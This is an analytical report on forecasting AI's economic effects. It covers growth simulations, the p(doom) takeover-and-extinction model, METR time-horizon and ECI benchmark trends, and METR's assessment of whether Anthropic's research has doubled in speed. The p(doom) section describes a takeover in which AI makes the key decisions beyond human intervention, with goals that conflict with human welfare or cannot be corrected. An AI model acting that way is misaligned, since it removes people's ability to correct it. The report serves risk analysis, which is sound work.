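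Across 1,000 simulations, growth averages 2.0 percent a year in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World. The mean difference is 3.8 percentage points, and the median difference is 2.6. By 2045, Agent World's economy is on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, but a small number of simulations with very high growth pull that average up. At the median growth rates, it would be about 65 percent larger. Agent World grows more slowly than Tool World in 2 percent of simulations, where hardware is scarce and the agents are inefficient.

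Three inputs explain most of the variation: the number of agents per unit of hardware, the share of output spent on hardware, and the agents' skill at research. The takeoff year matters much less, because it varies by only four years and because the number of agents per unit in Sytsma's formula depends on how far prices have fallen since 2025, not since takeoff. From 2030 onwards, a simulation with takeoff in 2026 therefore runs as many agents per unit as one with takeoff in 2030.

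Sytsma estimates that moving takeoff forward by one year is worth about 60 percent of a year's GDP, with a range from 20 to 380 percent. This is hard to accept because the calculation moves the whole later path of output forward by a year, which an earlier takeoff in the model wouldn't do. The calculation also counts a year of ordinary growth as part of the benefit. By the same method, an economy that grew at a steady 2 percent and never had a takeoff would gain about 20 percent of GDP, the bottom of Sytsma's range.

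The results show a second threshold, in the share of Agent World's researchers that are AI agents. Agent World grows only slightly faster than Tool World when that share is below a quarter, and far faster when it is at least 90 percent. In different places, the report puts the advantage by 2045 at more than 15, 25 and 30 percentage points a year. Sytsma concludes that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits.

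Part of this threshold follows from arithmetic. If the number of human researchers stays fixed, raising the AI share from 10 to 50 percent makes the research workforce 1.8 times as large, while raising it from 50 to 90 percent makes it five times as large. The simulations with a 90 percent share also likely have the cheapest agents and the most hardware, which would speed up growth in production as well. A policy that raised the share without changing those conditions might raise growth much less.

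Sytsma also assumes that Agent World is free of danger, in order to set an upper limit on the economic benefits. The report estimates that Tool World's safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the GDP of 2025 to make up for slower growth until 2045. The lower figure is for a planner who strongly dislikes risk and so gives little weight to the few simulations with enormous growth. Sytsma points out that both figures are low if the alternative includes a chance of human extinction.

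### A ramp without a threshold

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models AI as a gradual rise in three quantities: the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects (m), the fraction of that work people do with AI (d), and the productivity gain each time they use it (a, on a logarithmic scale). The first two follow S-curves, with a ceiling of 62.4 percent for m, the share of American workers in mainly cognitive jobs, and 100 percent for d. The third rises in a straight line.

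The resulting rise in productivity is roughly 0.6 × m × d × a, where 0.6 is workers' share of income. In the middle scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent by 2030. GDP rises more than productivity because automation also increases capital investment.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Fraction of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
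| Productivity gain per use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios. When they used the median answers from a survey of 10,980 American adults as inputs, the results were close to the substantial scenario.

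The paper describes the effects of the extreme scenario as transformative, but its equations stay the same all along the ramp, so a modeller who wanted a threshold would have to choose one, perhaps a growth rate of 10 percent a year. A growth threshold could be misleading in a longer simulation, because fast growth in this model comes from climbing the ramp. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of all work by 2030. If the same curves continued to 2035, it would do 61 percent, almost the ceiling. Any further boost would have to come from larger gains on the tasks AI already did, or from machines taking over physical work.

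Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out robotics. They also leave out catastrophic risk and some of the feedback between research and automation. In their model, research gets the same share of GDP with or without AI, and its discoveries don't make AI more capable. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, so the model can't produce the self-sustaining acceleration that growth theory allows.

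The three curves are also not tied to computation. *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* uses benchmark scores to estimate how computation improves AI's research ability, and its results show how hard it is to make that connection. Data on 131 AI systems imply that doubling performance takes about 50,000 times as much training computation, while data on 56 recent ones imply 78 times. Neither figure is a good basis for a long simulation, because the recent systems already average 67 percent on the benchmarks and a score cannot double from there.

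### A switch followed by a hazard

*The Economics of p(doom)* treats AI as a switch with several possible outcomes. The first step is the arrival of AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task, with probability p₁. The next is a takeover, in which AI makes the most important decisions and people can no longer intervene (p₂). The AI's goals may then conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃), or they may be good at first but impossible to correct when circumstances change (p₄). The probability of catastrophe, meaning extinction or permanent loss of human control, is

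p(doom) = p₁p₂[p₃ + (1 − p₃)p₄]

If all four probabilities are 50 percent, the result is 19 percent. The paper's values for the four are only illustrations, since its authors knew of no expert estimates.

Consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year without a takeover. After a takeover, it grows by 5 to 40 percent a year, because computers and robots can multiply much faster than people. The paper then examines how much extinction risk a planner acting for all of humanity should accept in return for this growth.

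The answer depends mainly on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. There is a limit to how well off people can become, however rich they get, only if θ is greater than 1. The paper describes 1.5 as realistic. The next table assumes growth of 30 percent after the takeover and a discount rate of 3 percent a year.

| What the planner would accept | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 |
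|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of immediate extinction | up to 45% | up to 0.28% | up to 0.001% |
| Certain extinction at a later date | after 42 years | after 196 years | after 379 years |
| Long-run yearly hazard | up to 1.7% | up to 0.009% | up to 0.00004% |

The growth rate affects the acceptable extinction risk far less when θ is above 1. With θ at 1.5, increasing growth after the takeover from 5 to 40 percent a year raises the acceptable chance of immediate extinction only from 0.11 to 0.30 percent.

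These very low figures also depend on how rich people are at the start. The model's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive, which looks more like yearly consumption in dollars than a realistic multiple. With θ at 1.5, people at that level already have 99.5 percent of the greatest possible welfare, so growth can add almost nothing. If today's consumption were 100 times the minimum, the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction under the same formula would be 6 percent instead of 0.28 percent. That is much less extreme, though still below many of the p(doom) estimates that the paper quotes from AI experts.

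The paper also considers a hazard that rises with consumption, for example because rapid growth causes environmental damage that the AI fails to correct. In one version, the yearly hazard is ε times the logarithm of consumption, where ε sets its strength. If consumption starts at the minimum and grows at rate g, humanity's expected lifespan after the takeover is √(π/(2εg)) years. With ε at 0.001, this is 177 years at 5 percent growth and 72 years at 30 percent. Faster growth therefore brings both wealth and extinction sooner. With θ at 1.5, the planner would reject the AI unless ε were almost exactly zero.

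In *The Economics of p(doom)*, explosive growth requires a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. Agent World has fast growth and no danger. The two models therefore make nearly opposite assumptions about what follows a similar threshold, and no direct evidence supports either one. A simulation that combined Agent World's growth with the hazards from *The Economics of p(doom)* would be more informative if it let growth and danger vary separately.

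### The effect of the crossing date

The clock in *The Economics of p(doom)* starts at the takeover, so the crossing date plays no part in its results. In a simulation that starts today, the date does matter, and a simple example shows how much. Suppose output is 1 today and grows by 2 percent a year until AI crosses the threshold, then by 5.8 percent, the average rates in Sytsma's two worlds. If the crossing comes ten years earlier, output at any date after both crossings is larger by a factor of

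(1.058 / 1.02)^10 = 1.44

This 44 percent advantage is permanent but doesn't grow. It equals about six and a half years of growth on the faster path. Its size depends on the growth rate after the crossing. At Agent World's median rate of 4.6 percent, the advantage is only 29 percent, whereas at 30 percent a year the economy that crosses earlier is 11 times as large as the other.

Over a century, an error in the growth rate after the crossing can change projected output more than an error in the crossing date. If the crossing comes in year 20, output in year 100 is 135 with later growth of 5.8 percent and 54 with 4.6 percent, a factor of 2.5. Getting the date wrong by ten years changes the result by a factor of only 1.44. A modeller estimating world output in 2125 should probably spend more effort on how AI affects growth than on whether the crossing comes in 2030 or 2040.

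### When a ceiling or a hazard matters more

The advantage of crossing the threshold early can disappear if output has a ceiling. Suppose output can never exceed 50 times today's level. An economy that crosses the threshold in year 20 reaches this ceiling in year 82, and one that crosses in year 30 reaches it in year 89, so the two are equally rich from year 89 on.

The same thing happens if AI raises growth only for a limited time, as it might in an economy that has finished automating cognitive work. If growth is 5.8 percent for thirty years after the crossing and then returns to 2 percent, both economies have had seventy slow years and thirty fast ones by year 100, and output is about 22 in each. If the boost lasted forty years, output would be 44 percent higher, so the length of the boost matters as much here as the crossing date does when the faster growth never ends.

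A yearly hazard after the crossing has the opposite effect, because an early crossing exposes the world to danger for longer. The table compares expected output in year 100, counting output as zero if a catastrophe has happened. Without a crossing, output would be 7.2.

| After the crossing | Crossing in year 20 | Crossing in year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8% growth, no hazard | 135 | 94 |
| 5.8% growth for 30 years, then 2% | 22 | 22 |
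| 5.8% growth, output limited to 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 5.8% growth, hazard of 1% a year | 61 (45% chance of survival) | 46 (49% chance of survival) |
| 5.8% growth, hazard of 5% a year | 2.2 (1.7% chance of survival) | 2.6 (2.8% chance of survival) |

With a hazard of 1 percent, the early crossing still gives higher expected output. At about 3.6 percent a year, the hazard exactly cancels the extra growth. Above that level, never crossing the threshold would give higher expected output.

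Expected output is a poor guide to whether the risk is worth taking, because great wealth in the worlds that survive can offset extinction in the others. With θ at 1.5 and growth of 5 percent, the planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* would accept a long-run hazard of only 0.004 percent a year, about 1/900 of the break-even hazard for expected output. A simulation of catastrophic risk should therefore report the chance of survival separately from output, so that readers can weigh the two.

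A delay can also be worthwhile at lower hazards if people use the time to make AI safer. Suppose waiting from year 20 to year 30 lets researchers cut the annual hazard from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The chance of surviving to year 100 then rises from 45 to 70 percent, and expected output rises from 61 to 66, despite ten fewer years of fast growth.

Simulations that last several centuries are especially sensitive to whether the hazard eventually declines. A constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year causes a catastrophe in 2 percent of runs over twenty years, in 39 percent over five hundred, and eventually in all of them. If the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and halves every twenty years, it adds up to a finite total, so about 75 percent of runs survive indefinitely, and moving the crossing date by ten years doesn't change that percentage.

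## Benchmark trends: steady, accelerating or levelling off

Most of these simulations need a growth rate for AI capability, and many also need a ceiling. The main evidence on both comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Two measures cover enough years to show a long trend. METR's time horizon rates AI by the length of the tasks it can do, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one scale.

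### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to work as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), reports about four attempts on a typical task. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29 percent of tasks that had no valid measurement.

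AI systems then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success, p, on a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50 percent time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and β measures how quickly the AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80 percent horizon is h(1/4)^(1/β).

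The 50 and 80 percent horizons can be far apart. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR results quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These figures imply a β of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would have roughly a one in four chance of finishing an eight-hour task, and it would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about half a minute or less. METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

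The 50 percent in a 50 percent horizon is also an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon can do what a new hire, rather than an experienced employee, might do in a day. Nearly all the tasks are technical and have clear criteria for success.

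### How the ECI combines benchmarks

A single benchmark is informative for only a few years at most, because weak AI systems score close to zero on it and strong ones close to 100 percent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method behind the ECI, which links benchmarks of different difficulty. It assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the capability of the AI system, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) keeps the score between 0 and 100 percent, and the score is 50 percent when C equals D. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce 1,324 scores, which 179 AI systems achieved on 38 benchmarks. Two systems that never took the same test are still comparable if other systems link their tests.

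The equation determines only differences between C and D, so the scale needs an arbitrary zero and unit. The paper takes both from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The published ECI uses the same method with rescaled numbers.

The best AI systems improved linearly, by about 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67). This is consistent with exponential growth in time horizons because, according to the paper, a system's horizon in minutes is roughly exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is its capability in the same units. A year's gain of 0.55 units therefore multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, which means it doubles about every four months. The ECI already behaves like a logarithm, so a modeller who puts it into the exponential growth rule in effect takes the exponential twice.

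A single scale also hides specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the method predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. An index with more coding tests would have put them further ahead.

### The trend up to November 2026

METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the logarithm of the time a task takes humans explained about 80 percent of the variation in average success rates between tasks. It also found that the time horizon of the best AI had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6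 months across METR's newer sets of tasks.

| Period or data | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original estimate, 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| Greenblatt, first part of 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR's newer task sets, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

A 12-hour horizon would reach a threshold of 2,000 hours, a working year, in 27 months if it doubled every 3.6 months and in 52 months if it doubled every seven.

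The shorter doubling times could mean that progress moved from one exponential to a steeper one, or that it is still speeding up, as the accelerating rule assumes. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Epoch AI sees a faster trend in the ECI starting in early 2024, which suggests a single change of pace. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR has since found growth 1.9 times as fast on Anthropic's own version of the index, but that finding covers only one company.

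The choice of reliability level can also determine whether a trend appears to accelerate. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about six months after GPT-5, had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours, roughly five times GPT-5's. Its 80 percent horizon was about an hour, only 2.4 times GPT-5's. The 80 percent figures imply a doubling time of nearly five months, slightly longer than Greenblatt's figure for 2025.

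Todd considered several explanations for the strong results of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's next major model. They included chance, an unusually large training run, general skills that carry over to longer tasks, and AI's help with research. Todd thought chance and the larger training run were the most plausible, and neither would be a reason to expect further acceleration.

The growth rate is fairly robust to errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks with few or no successful ones, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10 percent. The horizons are less certain, because they would all change by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical experts by as much as individuals differ from one another. This is only 1.2 doublings, or about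 four months of progress at the latest rate, so for a fast-growing index the error in the level matters less than the choice of trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which would affect the doubling time.

Some of METR's newer tasks require judgement, and AI does worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI systems designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff found useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train AI by rewarding success, which is much easier when a computer can check the answer, as in most coding and mathematics.

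This is a serious gap for any threshold that involves automated research, since choosing a research direction takes judgement and may not produce results for months. The 3.6-month doubling time is good evidence about tasks with checkable answers. A modeller needs a separate growth rate for the rest of research work and can't estimate one from a result of no useful designs.

### A projected plateau

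The best-known argument for a slowdown is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). It reanalyses METR's data on 15 leading AI systems, the latest being GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025, and offers two alternatives to exponential growth.

The simpler alternative is a single S-curve. Its inflection point, where growth in hours per month starts to slow, falls on 6 June 2025. An S-curve of this kind is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so doubling the horizons of models released around that date gives an estimate of the ceiling. METR's horizon was 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released that April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July, so the fit implies a ceiling between three and four hours.

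Later results rule this out. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025, before the paper came out, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its horizon as about five hours. For Opus 4.6, even the lower end of the 95 percent interval was 5.3 hours. METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, but METR (2026) found that the new estimates generally stayed within the old confidence intervals, so the change of tasks is unlikely to explain the forecast's error.

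The more complex alternative multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model's abilities and one for reasoning, the step-by-step working that developers began training models to do in 2024. The base curve has its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. Their product stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off.

With a doubling time of seven months, exponential growth would have raised the time horizon from o3's 92 minutes to about six and a half hours by July 2026. The projection put reasoning about halfway to its ceiling at that point, so reasoning could at most double the horizon again, to 13 hours, or somewhat more if base models were still improving. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February, and when METR added Mythos to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November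 update, several months after the projected slowdown, found continued exponential growth on its newer tasks. An exact comparison is impossible because the tasks differ, but this projection also looks wrong.

The paper's statistical case for a plateau was weak from the start. The single S-curve had a root mean square error of about 5 minutes against the measured horizons, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. An error measured in minutes depends almost entirely on the latest systems, because even a large percentage error on a horizon of a few seconds adds very little. METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, so a twofold error counts the same at any length. The paper concedes that the comparison is unfair and presents the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a refutation of METR.

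Its more lasting contribution is an explanation of how exponential growth could end. Several technologies that each follow an S-curve can together produce a long, nearly exponential rise if new ones take off as old ones level off. Progress then depends on further breakthroughs. However, no amount of growth could count against the theory if a modeller may add an S-curve whenever growth continues and attribute it to another breakthrough.

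### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

The failed projections illustrate a general problem with the logistic rule, which is that a logistic curve starts out very close to an exponential. When the index is at 1 percent of its ceiling, its growth rate and its level are both only 1 percent below those of an exponential with the same early growth. At every point on the curve, both gaps equal the ratio of the index to its ceiling. The table follows a logistic index whose doubling time starts at four months.

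| Share of ceiling reached | Distance below the exponential | Current doubling time | Months since reaching 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.0 months | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | 4.4 months | 14 |
| 25% | 25% | 5.3 months | 20 |
| 50% | 50% | 8 months | 27 |
| 90% | 90% | 40 months | 39 |

A slowdown in doubling time from 4.0 to 4.4 months would be hard to notice, because the choices that ErnestScribbler varied can shift METR's estimate by almost as much. Yet an index that has slowed to that rate is only about a year from half its ceiling. Single measurements are even noisier. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so a system could fall 50 percent below the exponential trend without anyone being sure of it.

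Estimating the ceiling is harder than detecting a slowdown. Under the logistic rule, the ceiling equals the current index divided by the proportional fall in its growth rate. If the index is a time horizon of 12 hours and its growth has slowed by 10 percent, the ceiling is 120 hours. If growth has slowed by 1 percent, the ceiling is 1,200 hours, and if it hasn't slowed at all, the ceiling can't be estimated from the data. METR says it doesn't fit logistic curves because small changes in early data produce very different ceilings.

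Steady growth can still rule out low ceilings. If a modeller is confident that growth has slowed by less than 10 percent, a logistic ceiling must be at least ten times the current level. Any upper limit on the ceiling has to come from other evidence, such as the physical limits on computation or estimates of how far software can improve.

The conclusion also depends on how growth slows. Under GATE's rule, growth starts to slow immediately, so an index with a ceiling 1,000 times its starting level has lost a third of its growth rate by the time it has risen tenfold. METR's horizons rose about a thousandfold between 2019 and early 2025, and then grew faster. This is strong evidence against a nearby ceiling if growth slows gradually, as in GATE, but much weaker evidence if growth is logistic, because logistic growth barely slows until the index is close to its ceiling.

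### When a benchmark runs out of hard tasks

Scores can also level off while capability keeps growing. For example, if a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 5 in the ECI's equation, and an AI's capability starts at 1.45 and rises by 0.55 units a year, the AI's score goes from 6 percent to 50 percent in the first year and to 94 percent in the second, but gains only 6 points in the third. A modeller who used the score as the capability index would mistake the test's ceiling for a limit on capability.

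METR's own tasks were close to this point by early 2026. METR (2026) noted that its original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. The longest task in the later set took 30 hours, and Todd estimated from other benchmarks that Mythos would have a 50 percent horizon of about 40 hours. When an AI solves nearly everything, its horizon depends on a handful of very long tasks, and the human times for many of these are guesses. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. By March, Cotra already considered that much too low, despite not taking the 12-hour figure literally.

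Adding harder tasks helps show whether a benchmark has become too easy or capability has levelled off. If newer systems do better than older ones on the harder tasks, the old benchmark was too easy to measure the improvement. If successive systems keep failing the same tasks on several benchmarks, with scores still well below the maximum, capability has probably stalled. METR's November update passed this check for tasks with verifiable answers.

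A benchmark can be too hard as well as too easy. GPT-2 and GPT-4 would both score about zero on the hardest mathematics tests, although GPT-4 is far more capable. METR's evaluation-design task may have the same problem, because AI could get much better at it before producing any design the staff found useful. The lack of any success shows that AI is below the required level, but not whether it is getting closer.

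### What this means for a threshold in hours

Stating a threshold as a time horizon means assuming that tasks get harder for AI in a regular way as they get longer. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR fits its curve on the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human takes. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated each task's difficulty from which systems had solved it, then allowed difficulty to rise with human time in any pattern.

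The time a task takes humans predicted its difficulty for AI well overall, but poorly between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, the curve is almost flat, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curves also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's method did, mainly for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

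A threshold in the flat range is a weak indicator of capability, because a slight improvement could carry an AI across most of the range. GPT-5's 80 percent horizon, at 25 minutes, was still inside the range even though its 50 percent horizon was well above it. A modeller who requires high reliability is therefore more likely to have this problem.

The larger problem is that nobody knows how difficulty rises with task length beyond about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the difficulty curve could turn flat or steep again there. Suppose the horizon has been doubling every four months and has reached 40 hours, a working week, and that the AI's underlying ability keeps improving at the same rate. If the curve keeps its slope, the horizon will reach 2,000 hours in 23 months. If the curve is half as steep beyond 40 hours, this will take 11 months, and if it is twice as steep, 45 months.

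Anyone who expects horizons to accelerate because each doubling is easier than the last is predicting that the difficulty curve flattens for long tasks. Tasks that long have not been measured, and they include all the horizons that forecasters have required of an Automated Coder, which range from one year to 125 years.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, and one of their results supports using METR's chart as a capability index. Their estimates of each system's general ability, which don't use hours, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly after rescaling. METR's numbers may therefore track ability better than the length of task an AI can do. That is good enough for estimating a growth rate, but a threshold set in hours loses much of its appeal, which was that people could picture what it meant.

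The time a task takes people is also a weaker guide to its difficulty for AI outside software. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI on everyday computer use and counts a task as hard if AI scores below 30 percent on average. Of the tasks that take people more than two hours, 76 percent are hard, but so are 44 percent of those that take less than half an hour. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

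*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap is just as large in real AI research. Naam used ECI scores to extend METR's trend to September 2026 and got an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for work inside the company. Part of the gap may come from converting ECI scores to time horizons, since 26.7 hours is close to the length of METR's longest task. But even if the real horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, a 133-fold gap would delay crossing a threshold by about 25 months. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than that between June and October.

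## Company data: the threshold of doubled progress

Public benchmarks don't show how good a company's unreleased models are or how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Modellers would like to know both, and AI companies have data on them. In 2026 Anthropic had to compare its data with a numerical threshold it had set for itself, and people who looked at much the same numbers disagreed about whether the company had crossed the threshold.

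### The two conditions

The threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public commitments on managing the risks of more capable AI. The version in force since July 2026 defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" by two conditions, which Cotra (2026) paraphrases in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that automated AI research is the cause, rather than faster growth in computation or other inputs.

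This threshold compares two growth rates, so the level of the capability index doesn't matter. An index that grows exponentially never crosses it, because its growth rate is constant. In the earlier worked example of accelerating growth, with e = 0.1, the growth rate doubles after ten years, when the index reaches 1,024. On a scale that already behaves like a logarithm, such as the ECI, a doubling means the trend line becomes twice as steep.

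AI can double the pace of progress while people still direct the work, so companies that watch only for full automation could miss this acceleration. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. METR also criticised the main evidence, a small staff survey with coarse questions, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR accepted that the risk from the models of that time was very low, but it based this judgement on other evidence.

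### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then looked much more closely. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the evaluators didn't ask to try the unreleased models themselves, so they relied on the company's own records of how those models performed.

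The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

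METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. Most of AI's contribution still came from helping people. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers at Anthropic described early signs that it soon might.

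Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the material that METR saw but could not describe.

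The redactions left the AECI estimate intact but removed much of the reasoning behind the 80 percent. Outsiders can therefore dispute METR's account of how fast the scores rose but have to trust its explanation of why. METR disclosed two reasons for caution. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Criticising a company's redactions could also, METR acknowledged, affect METR's own future access.

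### Who thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

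In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning. In the same week, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it.

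Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. The company had mixed incentives, since it was about to sell shares and investors might welcome faster progress. But Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry in September to slow down.

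All these readings involve numbers close to 2, so whether the threshold is met depends on small differences in wording. If Anthropic only has to *expect* a doubling, a company that "may" meet the threshold imminently is very near it. However, "may" is weaker than "expect", and the conditions as Cotra paraphrases them don't specify how confident Anthropic has to be.

### The width of the interval

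The estimated ratio is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so it is unclear whether the true ratio has reached 2. If the interval is treated as a rough probability distribution, the chance that it has is between 37 and 56 percent, depending on how the calculation accounts for the interval extending further above the estimate than below it.

The real uncertainty is larger than this interval. Brinsa points out that the interval covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models in the analysis. METR also tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed. These gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

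The estimates in the next table come from Anthropic and METR, except for the last row, which is an independent reanalysis of METR's graph from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the two estimates from Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany its new models.

| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
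|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku system card | about 1.7 |
| METR, from one indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |
| METR, main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, one-off jump followed by a steeper trend | 1.6 to 1.7 |

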